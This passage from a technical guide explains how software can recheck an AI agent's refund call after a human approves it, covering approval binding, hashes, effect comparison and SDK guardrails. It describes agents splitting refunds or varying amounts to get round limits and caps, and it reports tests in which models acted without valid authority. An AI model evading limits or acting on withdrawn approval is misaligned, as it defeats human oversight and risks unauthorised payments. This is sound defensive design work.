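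*Look Before You Leap*, a 2026 paper on checking agents' actions before they run, acknowledges that a strict check will sometimes refuse a valid action and describes this as recoverable, because the agent can repair the call and try again. But if the shop's rule is wrong, every retry will fail the same way, so the agent also needs a way to hand the case to a person.

Software can sometimes correct the call without the model. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* describes a component that converts dates and currencies to the format a tool expects. Turning "180,00" into 180 is harmless, but reducing 280 euros to 240 would be a new decision about how much to refund. Either correction has to happen before the reviewer sees the call.

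The shop should limit repeated attempts, perhaps by stopping the run and notifying an employee after three failed proposals for an order. It should count failures by order, not by exact arguments, or an agent could try 280, 279 and 278 euros and have each counted as a new request. The count also has to be kept outside the conversation, because a guardrail may remove blocked calls from it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that does this and returns an error explaining how to fix the call.

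A cap on attempts does not stop an agent from working around a limit. If the agent is told that refunds over 200 euros are not allowed, it might propose two refunds of 120 euros on the same order. Each would be under the limit, but together they would return the full 240 euros. To prevent this, the shop would have to apply the limit to the order's total refunds, including those awaiting approval.

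### What to leave for later

A slow check is often better before approval than after it. If a fraud check takes two minutes, the delay hardly matters before a three-hour wait for approval, but after approval it would give the order two more minutes to change. The software can also run the fraud check while the request waits, as long as the refund cannot run without its result.

Some checks need private data that the reviewer does not. The software can read a full card number and show the reviewer only the last four digits, or read the details of an earlier fraud case and show only "no fraud warning". This follows OpenAI's advice to give the reviewer only the context needed to evaluate the action. If the private detail would affect the decision, the request should go to someone authorized to see it.

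The software should spend less effort at 10:00 checking facts that are almost certain to change. If the customer had paid in dollars, the exchange rate at 10:00 would be only an estimate of the rate at 13:00. The approval request can show it, labeled as an estimate, and the recheck reads the current rate. If the refund needs a password that expires after a minute, the software should obtain it only when the refund is about to run.

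A failure can be temporary too. If the shop's refund account is empty at 10:00 but will receive money at noon, rejecting the request would block a refund that could succeed at 13:00. The software should warn the reviewer and check the balance again after approval. If the customer asked for the refund after the deadline, waiting would not help, so the first check should reject the call.

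## Recording exactly what was approved

When the reviewer approves the refund at 13:00, the shop's software can look up the card on file, but it also needs a record of the card the reviewer saw to tell whether the card has changed. Other tests need only current facts. To enforce the refund limit, for example, the recheck compares 180 euros with the current limit.

*Binding* an approval means tying it to particular content, so that it is void if the content changes. An ordinary log does not do this. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the log entry "Alice approved", which does not identify what she approved, which steps led to the action or which version of the policy was in force.

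### A precedent in payment law

European law requires a binding of this kind for online payments. According to the EBA, the European Banking Authority, the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires providers to authenticate the payer in a way that links an electronic remote payment to a specific amount and a specific payee. The details are in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in a chapter entitled *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The article calls this *dynamic linking* and has four requirements:

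- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the provider accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

If malicious software raises a payment from 180 to 1,800 euros after the customer approves it, the code no longer works. Providers must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering, because the code is useless if the screen shows a different payment from the one the code is for.

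These rules cover customers making payments, but a shop can apply the same principle to employees approving an agent's refunds. It would have to define the payee carefully, because an approval bound to the customer's name would remain valid after change C, the new card, while one bound to the card's identifier would not.

The article also allows one code for a batch of payments, specific to the total amount and the payees. Moving 50 euros from one payee to another in the batch changes neither the total nor the payees. A shop that lets a reviewer approve ten refunds at once should therefore bind the approval to each refund's amount as well as the total.

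### What an approval can be bound to

Agent software can bind an approval to something as broad as a session or as narrow as one effect. The table lists five possibilities for the refund. Each approval also remains valid after any of the changes in the rows below it.

| The approval is bound to | What can change without voiding it |
|---|---|
| The session | The tool, so the agent could do something other than issue a refund |
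| The refund tool | The order and the amount |
| The call's identifier | The arguments, if software alters them and keeps the identifier |
| The literal arguments | The card that receives the money |
| The resolved effect | The refundable amount, the limit and everybody's permissions |

Products differ in what they tie an approval to. ChatGPT Actions, which let ChatGPT call outside services, tie it to the tool and not to the literal command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Santos-Grueiro examined how several software kits handle approval. LangChain matches each decision to a waiting call by its position in the list, so a decision could attach to the wrong call if other software reordered the list. OpenHands, a kit for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision by the call's identifier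 and a fingerprint of its arguments. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten systems that run agents. They could measure how approvals were bound to calls in eight of them, and four of those eight let the call change after approval.

Binding the approval to the effect catches change C, because the money would go to a different card, but not change A, the colleague's refund, because the effect is still "180 euros to this card". To catch that, the recheck has to apply the rule again with current figures.

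Tying the approval to the order's version number would be too strict, because change B, the new phone number, would void the approval. For values that normally fluctuate, the reviewer can approve a range. In *AID-Guard* (2026), users approve effects together with their bounds. If the customer had paid in dollars, the reviewer could approve a refund of up to 210 dollars, so that a small change in the exchange rate would not require a new decision.

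### The approval record

Software has to write two calls the same way before it can compare them. One program may put the order number before the amount and another after it, or one may write 180 and another 180.00. The software therefore converts each call to a *canonical form*, a fixed way of writing it. For the refund, it might sort the arguments alphabetically, express the amount in cents and add the currency if the agent left it out.

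*Faramesh* requires every action to have exactly one canonical form, and two proposals with the same effect to produce the same form. The form includes who is acting, the operation, its target and its parameters. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and prompts, which are too unstable to use for enforcement. But a form that discards too much is dangerous. If it rounded amounts to whole euros, an approval of 180.00 euros would also cover 180.40.

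The software then calculates a short fingerprint of the canonical form, called a *hash*. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a different text that produces it. Changing the amount from 18000 to 18001 cents gives a different hash.

The approval record stores the hash with the other facts that the recheck needs. For the refund, it might look like this:

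| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Arguments | amount 18000 cents, currency EUR, order 5512 |
| Hash of the call | 4b1e…c07a |
| Effect | 180 euros to card record 81 |
| Hash of the effect | d902…6f3b |
| Snapshot at 10:00 | order version 7, refundable 240 euros, limit 200 euros |
| Tool version | refund function 3.2 |
| Reviewer | employee 31 |
| Approved | 13:00 |
| Expires | 13:15 |
| Single-use marker | unused |

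Separate hashes let the recheck distinguish an altered call from a changed card. The record should also contain the values themselves, because nobody can read the old amount from a hash.

The record in UT Austin's slides is similar. It contains a hash of the request, the approver's identity, the time of approval, an expiry 15 minutes later and a *nonce* (a random value that the software accepts only once). Before acting, the program confirms that the approval has not expired, the hash still matches and the nonce is unused. In the slides' example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz. The request includes the conditions that the quiz is unpublished and has no attempts yet. The hash covers the wording of these conditions, but the program still has to check whether they are true.

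The agent must not be able to write to the record, or it could change the amount and the hash together. Bindschaedler and colleagues store approvals in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. They tested the design by reconstructing records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that software can produce such records from real work, but they did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

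### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes of the two calls match, the arguments are the same, but the order may still have changed, as in changes A, B and C. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) measured a similar problem in software projects. In 296 of 542 commits (recorded sets of changes to a project's files), the approved object stayed the same while related files changed. When an agent had to name those related files, it gave five sets for a single task. Developers should therefore specify what the snapshot covers rather than leave the choice to the agent.

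A system can also prevent argument changes instead of detecting them. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) does this by restoring the saved call after approval. But restoring the call does not involve reading the order again, so change A goes undetected, just as it does when the hashes match.

Restoring references can alter the outcome of change C. If the saved call includes the identifier of the old card, the refund goes to the card the reviewer saw. That is right if a thief added the new card, but wrong if the customer had lost the old one. Software that restores the saved identifier should therefore compare it with the card now on file and ask a person if they differ.

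### EffectMatch: approving the result of a call

EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, binds an approval to the changes that a call may make. It works in five steps:

1. The application writes a *manifest* of the objects the action may touch, the changes it may make and what must stay the same.
2. A user or the application's policy confirms the manifest. The software shows the approver a canonical form of it and signs the same content.
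3. The software binds the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, the policy, an expiry time and one particular execution.
4. Before the action can have any effect, the software claims the approval for that execution. A retry then finds the approval already used, even if the program crashed after claiming it.
5. Where the database allows, the software makes the changes provisionally, records them and compares them with the manifest. It makes them permanent only if they match.

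One of the test tasks is a partial cancellation. The phone has arrived, but the phone case has not shipped. The manifest permits these changes and no others:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | partially delivered | partially cancelled |
| Status of the case | confirmed | cancelled |
| Refund for the case | none | 35 |
| Refund method | none | split |

When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result, although the call had cancelled the right item.

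The main tests used three public database tasks and twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. The researchers worked out the approved results in advance from the requests, the initial data and the rules. They then introduced faults and ran each combination of task and fault three times. In the database tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 27 runs with an extra write, a missing row or a wrong value. Direct execution accepted all 27, and so did a rule that checked only the visible operation and the table it named.

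In the twelve other tasks, the faults produced a wrong result in 117 of 144 runs, and EffectMatch rejected all 117. In the remaining 27, a repeated call made no difference to the result, and EffectMatch accepted them. It also accepted all 45 fault-free runs across the two groups.

Another test covered 45 runs in which the result was correct but the approval belonged to a different execution. EffectMatch rejected all 45. Without the binding to the execution and the initial state, it accepted all of them. Comparing results therefore cannot replace checking whether an approval belongs to the particular action.

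The researchers placed the faults in data that EffectMatch monitors, so the perfect scores show that the comparison works when the manifest is right, but not how often a company would write a wrong or incomplete one. The researchers wrote the task specifications by hand. In a larger comparison of 206 tasks, they took the approved result from an earlier fault-free run, which tests enforcement but not how well anyone can work out the correct result beforehand.

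A manifest for the 180-euro refund would state that the refundable amount falls from 240 to 60 euros. After change A, that amount would start at 140 euros, so the refund would no longer match the manifest. Change B would void the approval only if the shop used the order's version number as the state of the task. The payment takes effect outside the shop's database, so EffectMatch can constrain the payment request and check the outcome afterwards, but it can't reverse the payment.

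### How long an approval should last

An expiry time on the approval limits how much can change between the decision and the action. At the earlier rate of one relevant change per eight hours, the chance of a change during a 15-minute approval is about 3%. But the expiry does not cover the three hours before the decision, when the chance is 31%, so the shop also needs to limit the age of the snapshot. If the reviewer opens the request at 12:55, the software can repeat the first check, show her the current order and save a new snapshot.

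A very short expiry wastes reviewers' time. If the payment service is down for half an hour, a 15-minute approval lapses and the reviewer has to decide on the same refund again. The shop should measure how long approved refunds normally take to run, including retries, and set the expiry somewhat above that.

A long expiry can keep a withdrawn approval in force. In one of Santos-Grueiro's designs, an approval service issues a single-use grant that another service can accept without asking again. If the owner withdraws the original approval, the grant still works until it expires. Clock errors can extend that time by up to two seconds if each service's clock may be wrong by one second.

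Extending approvals is not the only way to avoid repeated reviews. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow software to reuse an earlier decision under three conditions:

- The policy version is the same.
- The facts of the new case match those of the old one in canonical form.
- The reviewer's credentials are still sufficient.

The software then writes a new record that points to the original decision. The facts it compares must include everything that mattered to that decision. Suppose they included the order number and the amount but not the refundable sum. If the shop's refund limit applied only to each call, the software could reuse the approval after the shop had refunded the 180 euros. The customer would then receive a total of 360 euros on a 240-euro order.

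### When the reviewer edits the call

If the reviewer changes the refund from 180 to 190 euros, the software has to rerun the first check on the edited call, show her the new result and tie her approval to that result when she confirms. Even small edits need this, because one wrong digit in the order number could send the money to another customer's card. The new check would show her that card before she approves. If the check fails, the software should send the error message to her, not to the model.

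Bindschaedler and colleagues record an edit with separate hashes of the original, the edit and the result. The software applies the edit before saving the record, and only the resulting version may run. Any later alteration voids the approval. If the shop also keeps the values, an auditor can see that the agent proposed 180 euros and the reviewer chose 190.

The reviewer has now written part of the call she is approving, so for large amounts the shop may want a second person to approve the edited version. The software also has to send the model the final amount, because otherwise the agent may promise the customer 180 euros.

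### What the request must show

A record can contain details the reviewer never saw. If it includes the card's identifier but her screen showed only "refund 180 euros", a matching hash does not mean she approved the card. Two of the flaws Santos-Grueiro collected were of this type. Cursor and OpenClaw each displayed a command without some of its arguments, then ran the full command.

The software should therefore produce the screen and the hash from the same content, as EffectMatch does. *AID-Guard* displays every field that affects what the approval permits. A language model may draft the manifest, but the draft takes effect only after the user reviews and signs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record which version of the display software showed the request, so an auditor can reconstruct the screen.

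Even a complete list of a tool call's arguments can fail to show what data the agent will send. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv`, which contains the raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and a reviewer can't tell from the file's name that it contains those rows.

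They tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person decided on six harmful and six harmless requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
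| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. There is only weak evidence that stating the consequence helped further. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, so employees who review requests every day might do better or worse.

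For the refund, the screen can state the consequence in one sentence: "This pays 180 euros to the card ending 4417 and leaves 60 of the 240 euros refundable." It should also show the order number, the customer's reason for asking, the time of these figures and how long the approval will last.

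## Checking the call again after approval

When the reviewer approves the refund at 13:00, the shop's software has her approval record, the saved call and the snapshot from 10:00. It can carry out the recheck in seven steps:

1. Confirm that the approval is genuine, unexpired and unused, and that nobody has withdrawn it. The record must come from a store that the agent cannot write to.
2. Compare the call about to run with the approved one. It must still be for 18000 cents on order 5512, and the installed refund function must still be version 3.2.
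3. Read the current state from its source, including the order, the refunds made so far and the card on file.
4. Test authority and rules as they stand now. The agent must still have permission to issue refunds, and 180 euros must be within the current limit and the current refundable amount.
5. Resolve references again. The call names no card, so the software finds out which card the refund function would now use.
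6. Compare the resulting effect with the approved one, which was 180 euros to card record 81.
7. Decide. The refund runs only if every step passes. If the software cannot complete a step, it fails closed.

As in the first check, the steps that need few lookups come first. The software should read the facts in steps 3 to 5 as late as possible, because they can change again after it reads them.

### Checking the approval and the current state

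Someone can withdraw an approval before it is used or expires. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a program that checked the scope, remaining uses and expiry of a user's consent before publishing something. The program did not compare the version of the saved consent with the current version, so it still acted on consent that had been revoked.

In another program from the same study, each request had its own stored decision, but all requests shared one version number. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, and the program could then run request B using B's old decision. The program had passed its original tests. If a shop's refund approvals shared a version number, rechecking one refund could likewise make an outdated decision on another look current, so each approval record needs its own version number.

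The software also has to test every condition against the same approval. Suppose the refund now goes to a new card (change C), and a second reviewer approves paying that card but then withdraws her approval. The first reviewer's approval, which is for the old card, is still in force. If the software checks separately whether the order has an approval in force and whether the new card appears in an approval, both checks pass, even though no approval for paying the new card is in force. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake *evidence pooling*.

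The second check reads the current state from the system that the shop's staff and programs update. Many databases also answer queries from copies that receive changes slightly later, so a copy might still return version 7 after the order has moved to version 8. The model's conversation is an even worse source because it can contain outdated or manipulated text, as *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* points out.

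Developers may have to write most of these steps themselves. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval component nor OpenHands rereads the approval policy or any outside records when an approved tool runs. In tests with LangChain, an added check blocked 28 writes in 23 runs. LangChain made those writes without valid authority in matching runs that didn't have the check.

Instructing the model to do the recheck is not enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with an instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the approval or one of the facts behind it changed. Some of these changes were invisible to the agents' ordinary tools, so one version of the test added a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often four of the models went ahead without valid authority, out of 36 runs:

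| Model | No signal | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 26 |

The provider of the fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused some requests. In the remaining runs, the model went ahead in 17 of 22 without a signal and 17 of 27 with the tool. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool consistently, but it still missed two changes. When the service itself checked authority as part of each write, no unauthorised change went through.

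### Three decision rules

Once the software has current facts, it needs a rule for deciding whether they still support the refund. It can use one or more of these:

- *Snapshot equality* refuses the call if anything recorded at the first check has changed.
- *Rule re-evaluation* refuses the call if a permission or business rule now fails.
- *Effect comparison* refuses the call if its effect now goes beyond the approved effect.

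Sets give "goes beyond" an exact meaning. Let *E*₀ be the set of changes that the reviewer approved and *E*₁ the set that the call would make now. The call passes if

*E*₁ ⊆ *E*₀

The call can therefore make only changes that the reviewer approved, and a single change outside *E*₀ leads to a refusal. In the mailing list example, *E*₀ contains an email to each of 12 members. If a thirteenth joins, *E*₁ contains an email outside *E*₀, and the call fails the check. If a member leaves instead, the remaining 11 emails are all in *E*₀, and the call passes. Comparing only the number of emails would miss a case where one member leaves and another joins, because the total stays at 12.

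For the refund, *E*₀ contains one change, a payment of 180 euros to card record 81. The next table applies the three rules to changes A, B and C and to three others. It uses the snapshot from the first check, which holds the order's version, the refundable amount, the card and the agent's limit.

| Change during the wait | Snapshot equality | Rule re-evaluation | Effect comparison | Right decision |
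|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a colleague refunds 100 euros, leaving 140 | Refuse | Refuse | Pass | Refuse |
| B: new phone number | Refuse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C: new card | Refuse | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |
| The limit falls to 150 euros, including for waiting requests | Refuse | Refuse | Pass | Refuse |
| The limit rises to 300 euros | Refuse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Other refunds use up the day's budget | Pass | Refuse | Pass | Refuse |

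Effect comparison misses change A unless the description of the effect includes the balance left on the order, as an EffectMatch manifest does. It can't detect a lower limit or a lost permission, however the effect is described, because neither changes what the refund does. Rule re-evaluation misses change C because the shop has no rule about which card a customer may use. The shop therefore needs both checks, and refusing the call when either one fails gives the right decision in all six rows.

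Snapshot equality is often too strict. It overblocks by stopping the refund after a new phone number and even after the shop raises the limit. Removing the order's version number from the snapshot would solve the first problem but not the second. Equality would also still refuse a valid refund if the colleague in change A had refunded only 20 euros. The remaining 220 euros would cover the refund of 180, but the check would fail because 220 does not equal 240.

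The last row shows that snapshot equality can also be too lenient. The snapshot doesn't include the day's total refunds, so it stays the same even when the budget has been used up.

### Where equality is still useful

A reviewer may rely on a fact that no rule covers. Suppose she approves the refund because the customer wrote that the goods arrived broken, but the customer wrote again at 11:30 to ask for a replacement instead. If her screen still shows only the first message, she won't know. The refund breaks no rule and its effect hasn't changed, so the other two checks let it through. The software can catch this by comparing the latest message in the conversation with the one on her screen and refusing the refund if they differ.

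TYPO3's *ADR-184*, a design record for website management software, uses equality in this limited way. It ties an approval to the values that the preview showed the approver. A second check compares the tool call with the one the approver reviewed. TYPO3 keeps the checks separate because they fail for different reasons. The software completely controls the call, but people can edit the page or record that the call will change.

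The recheck in UT Austin's slides also tests a short list of facts. Besides the conditions written into the quiz request, the program confirms that the file's hash, the code version and the list of recipients have not changed since the review. If any has changed, the slides advise preparing a new request and never reusing the old approval.

A check that compares only values can miss a change in the source. In an experiment in *Global Coherence* (2026), eight sources each supplied three documents, and each document recorded which revision of its source it used. The researchers then replaced one source with a new revision that contained the same value. Checks on the values accepted the outdated documents in all eight cases, while checks that reread the revisions immediately before the action accepted none. The researchers built this pipeline to isolate the fault, so the result doesn't show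 how often it occurs.

A new revision with the same value is often harmless for a refund. If the warehouse corrects a spelling mistake in its report on the returned goods, the reviewer's decision still stands. The shop should compare revisions only when the source itself matters, for instance if the refund depends on an inspector's signed report and the inspector has withdrawn it.

### Repeated, smaller and standing effects

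An ordinary set lists each change only once, so it cannot distinguish one refund of 180 euros to card record 81 from two. Zhang and colleagues instead use *multisets*, which also record how many times each change occurs, so two identical refunds exceed an approval for one.

Ranges need a limit on the total as well. If the reviewer approves payments of up to 180 euros to the card, two payments of 100 euros are each within the range but total 200 euros. *Matoi* (2026), a design for deciding when an agent's authorisation still holds, allows the state to change as long as the new effects stay within an approved bound. It also requires the software to track what remains of the total budget and to refuse automatic execution if evidence is missing.

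Containment allows a call's effect to shrink after approval, which is usually harmless. Suppose a reviewer approves deleting 40 unused accounts, and one owner logs in during the wait. The query now finds 39, all among the original 40, and deleting them is what the reviewer wanted. But a smaller effect can do harm when changes belong together. Suppose the reviewer approves cancelling a customer's order for a phone case and refunding her. If the call cancels the order but omits the refund, it makes only approved changes, but the customer has paid for a case she won't receive.

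Zhang and colleagues therefore require the approved and actual effects to be equal, so that a missing change fails just as an extra one does. If their software cannot establish the complete effect, it classifies the result as indeterminate and does not treat it as a success. Equality would catch the missing refund, but it would also stop the deletion of the 39 accounts. Developers can get both results right by defining a set *R* of changes that must happen and requiring

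*R* ⊆ *E*₁ ⊆ *E*₀

For the cancelled phone case, *R* contains the cancellation and the refund. For the unused accounts, *R* is empty, so the software may skip some of the accounts the reviewer approved for deletion but may not delete any others.

Containment also lets a person approve a kind of action once. A shop could allow refunds of up to 50 euros to the card used for the purchase, with a limit of 500 euros in total for the week, and check each new refund against those bounds. According to Santos-Grueiro, such a standing permission is sufficient only if its recorded scope covers the operation's full input. A scope of "small refunds" would not be enough, because it doesn't specify which card to refund.

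*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested permissions with boundaries on 16 people. Its system, ConLeash, lets users choose "Always Allow" within a boundary, while the comparison interface offered it for a whole tool. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the comparison interface. ConLeash then allowed 41.9% of tool calls without asking again.

Asking users fewer questions may help, since only three of the 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully. But a carelessly chosen boundary affects every later call that falls within it, and the study was too small to show how often users choose badly.

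### How the rules perform in tests

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* compared several ways of tying an approval to a call. Its own system, EffectGuard, does a dry run of a risky action and asks the user to approve the resolved effect. Immediately before execution, it checks that the effect still falls within the approved one. Language models made 1,377 valid proposals for tool calls across four controlled domains whose records could change. The researchers tested each domain with four designs of API, the interface through which software calls a tool.

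| What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval of the tool, the session or the arguments | Unsafe broadened effects in 7.8% of proposals |
| Approval of the resolved arguments | Applicable to 49.0% of cases, with some unsafe effects |
| Snapshot equality | No unsafe effects, but overblocking |
| EffectGuard | No unsafe effects and no overblocking |

The 7.8% is about 107 proposals in which the call did more than the user had approved. Tying the approval to the arguments did not prevent this.

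Approving resolved arguments means the software replaces names and queries in the call with what they currently stand for. For example, it replaces a mailing list's name with the list of members. This approach worked well where it was possible, but it failed when a pointer moved or a default changed, as in change C, where the call has no card argument to resolve.

Stale approvals were considerably more likely with tools that accept a changeable name or query than with tools that require concrete values. A shop could therefore make the card identifier a required argument of its refund function. If the card then changed after approval, the money could not go to the new card unless the call changed too, but the software would still have to check that the old card was valid.

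These results support effect comparison over snapshot equality, but they come from controlled domains. How often an effect broadens depends on the records and changes the researchers set up, so 7.8% is not an estimate for a real shop. EffectGuard's perfect score also depends on dry runs that show the whole effect, which real services may not offer. Only broadened effects count as failures here, so change A would not count as one.

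*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* tested what happens when a recheck covers only part of what can change. The test used 10,302 tool calls proposed by agents in AgentDojo. After the first check, a separate program altered permissions, procedures or targets, or changed nothing. Afterwards, 4,403 calls were invalid and 5,899 were still valid.

| What the software checked | Invalid calls that ran |
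|---|---|
| First check only | 100% |
| First check, then the action | 60.5% |
| First check, then permissions and related state | 39.0% |
| First check, then both | 0% |

All four versions let every valid call through, so the improvement did not come from simply refusing more calls. Here too the changes were artificial, and the checker read every fact that the program could alter. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks designed by other researchers, the full check still let invalid effects through in 25% of cases. Most of these involved facts it did not read, such as where data had come from or who had signed an earlier step. The same would happen in the shop if the recheck left out the day's refund budget.

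The recheck takes little time. In a separate timing test that included recording that an approval had been used, half of the checks took less than 21.1 milliseconds and 99% took less than 62.2 milliseconds. Looking up records in other companies' systems would add to this, but the delay would still be tiny compared with a three-hour wait.

### Does the recheck override the reviewer?

Somebody might object that a person has already approved the refund, and that code should not overrule her. But her approval is only one of the conditions for paying it. Santos-Grueiro's model requires five things to hold together when an action takes effect:

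- a permission that is still in force
- current facts
- completed prerequisites
- a match between the request and the permission
- a route of execution that nobody has cancelled

Approval only gives permission, so the other four still need to be checked. Similarly, a manager can sign an expense claim when the account has no money to pay it.

In change A, the recheck also doesn't override the reviewer's decision. She approved a refund of 180 euros on the basis that her screen showed 240 euros as refundable. She never decided whether to pay 180 euros when only 140 are left.

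The objection is stronger if she knew about the problem. Suppose her screen showed that 140 euros were left and she approved 180 anyway, as compensation for a bad experience. Refusing that refund would go against her decision. It should go through only if the shop lets her make exceptions to that limit, and the software can't tell an exception from a mistake unless she says it's intentional.

A rule may also become looser while a request waits, but this should not widen the approval. *AID-Guard* evaluates the request under both the approved policy and the current one. The result cannot require weaker confirmation than the user approved or exceed the approved maximum risk. For example, if the shop raised the agent's limit to 300 euros, the reviewer's approval would still cover only 180 euros.

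### Deliberate exceptions

The shop has to decide in advance which rules a reviewer may waive and how far. The 200-euro limit is a good candidate, because it exists to make sure a person considers larger refunds. A block on prepaid cards after a fraud is a poor one, because the reviewer may not know what the fraud team knows.

Suppose the reviewer raises the refund from 180 to 210 euros to cover shipping, and the shop lets her approve up to 250. The software can store the exception with the approval record:

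| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule | agent's refund limit, 200 euros |
| Allowed instead | 210 euros |
| Applies to | this call only, identified by its hash |
| Reason | shipping costs after a late delivery |
| Granted by | employee 31, who may approve up to 250 euros |
| Expires | 13:15 |

The recheck then compares the refund with 210 euros instead of 200 and applies every other rule as usual. An "override" setting that skipped the recheck would be dangerous because the refund would also go through after change C, even though the reviewer agreed to a higher amount, not to a different card.

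The record includes the original limit because that limit may also change. If the shop lowers it to 150 euros at 13:05, the excess grows to 60 euros, but the reviewer accepted only 10. The software should then ask her again, unless the shop has decided that exceptions remain valid after such changes.

It also has to save the exception before the refund runs, and refuse the refund if saving fails. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) reports that when the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and continued, so an agent could make a destructive change with no record of who had approved it.

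Emergencies may need a separate procedure, often called *break-glass* access after the glass that covers a fire alarm. The shop might need one if the system that stores its refund limits fails during a product recall. UT Austin's slides recommend stronger proof of identity, logging and a review afterwards. They also warn against assuming permission when an operator is unavailable, so the refund has to wait if nobody can authorise the emergency procedure.

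The shop should count how often reviewers waive each rule. If they waive the 200-euro limit several times a day for ordinary shipping costs, the limit is probably too low, and reviewers may start granting exceptions without reading the requests.

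## Running the same guardrails before and after approval

The first check and the recheck share many tests, such as comparing 180 euros with the refundable amount. A developer can therefore write one guardrail for both and attach it to the refund tool, but only if the software kit runs guardrails at both 10:00 and 13:00 and running the guardrail twice does no harm.

Even then, a plain rerun would miss change C, the new card, unless the guardrail can also read the approval record.

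### One refund in the Agents SDK

Suppose the shop uses OpenAI's Agents SDK and has attached a tool input guardrail to its refund function. The refund then goes through these steps:

1. At 10:00 the model proposes the refund, and the SDK evaluates the tool's approval rule. If the rule is a function, it receives the run's context, the parsed arguments and the call's identifier.
2. The SDK looks for a stored decision that covers the call. It finds none, so it records an interruption.
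3. The run returns the interruption and its state, which the application saves.
4. At 13:00 the application loads the state, records the reviewer's approval under the call's identifier and resumes the run.
5. The SDK finds the approval and runs the refund function. The guardrail must have run by then, but it could have done so in step 2, in step 5 or in both.

The approval rule is a poor place for the first check, even though it runs before the reviewer sees anything. It can only return true or false, and false means that the call needs no approval. If the rule returned false for a refund of 280 euros because the amount was invalid, the SDK would skip the pause and go on towards paying it.

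A refund can also involve two pauses for approval. If the support agent uses a separate refunds agent as a tool, the shop can require approval once to start that agent and again when it proposes a refund. OpenAI treats these as separate approvals. The check before approval belongs at the second pause, because there is no refund amount to check until then.

The application can answer some pending requests and leave others for later. If the agent proposes a refund and the cancellation of an item, and the reviewer approves only the cancellation, the SDK can cancel the item while the refund stays pending. The cancellation may then change the amount that the refund's first check relied on.

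### When the guardrail runs

OpenAI's guides don't specify whether tool guardrails run before or after human approval. The JavaScript guide to guardrails says they run before every tool call executes, but it doesn't mention approval. The approval guides for Python and JavaScript don't mention tool guardrails.

The documented run settings don't make clear the order of guardrails and approval either. An early edition of OpenAI's *Run Config*, the Python reference, lists no setting for it. OpenAI's *RunConfig*, the JavaScript reference, lists `toolExecution` but describes it only as "SDK-side execution settings for local tool calls".

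A developer can test the installed version in three steps:

1. Create a harmless tool that always needs approval. Give it a guardrail that writes a line to a log and allows the call.
2. Run the agent until it returns the interruption, and count the lines.
3. Save the state, load it in another process, approve the call, resume the run and count the new lines.

| Lines before approval | New lines after approval | What the guardrail does |
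|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Works only as a recheck, so reviewers see calls that it has not tested |
| 1 | 0 | Works only as a first check, so it misses drift |
| 1 | 1 | Works as both |

The Python and JavaScript versions need separate tests because they may behave differently. The shop should also repeat the test after every update. Version 0.8.0 of the Python kit added the approval flow on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) lists 73 later releases, up to version 0.26.0 on 24 November.

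### Checks that do not depend on the order

The shop can avoid the question by calling its checks from its own code. Before approval, the application receives each interruption with the tool's name and arguments. It can run the first check on them and show the request to a reviewer only if the call passes. If the call fails the check, the application rejects it and resumes the run so the model can propose a better call.

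The application needs to tell the model why the call failed. According to OpenAI, a JavaScript application can attach a message to each rejection. For Python, OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a function that receives the call's identifier, so it can look up the reason and write the message. The sample message is worded for a rejection by a human reviewer. The shop should change that wording for automatic rejections, or the agent may tell the customer that an employee turned down the refund.

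After approval, the refund function can run the recheck itself before it pays. This follows OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. The guardrail can still catch further mistakes, but the refund no longer depends on when the guardrail runs.

### Tools that guardrails do not cover

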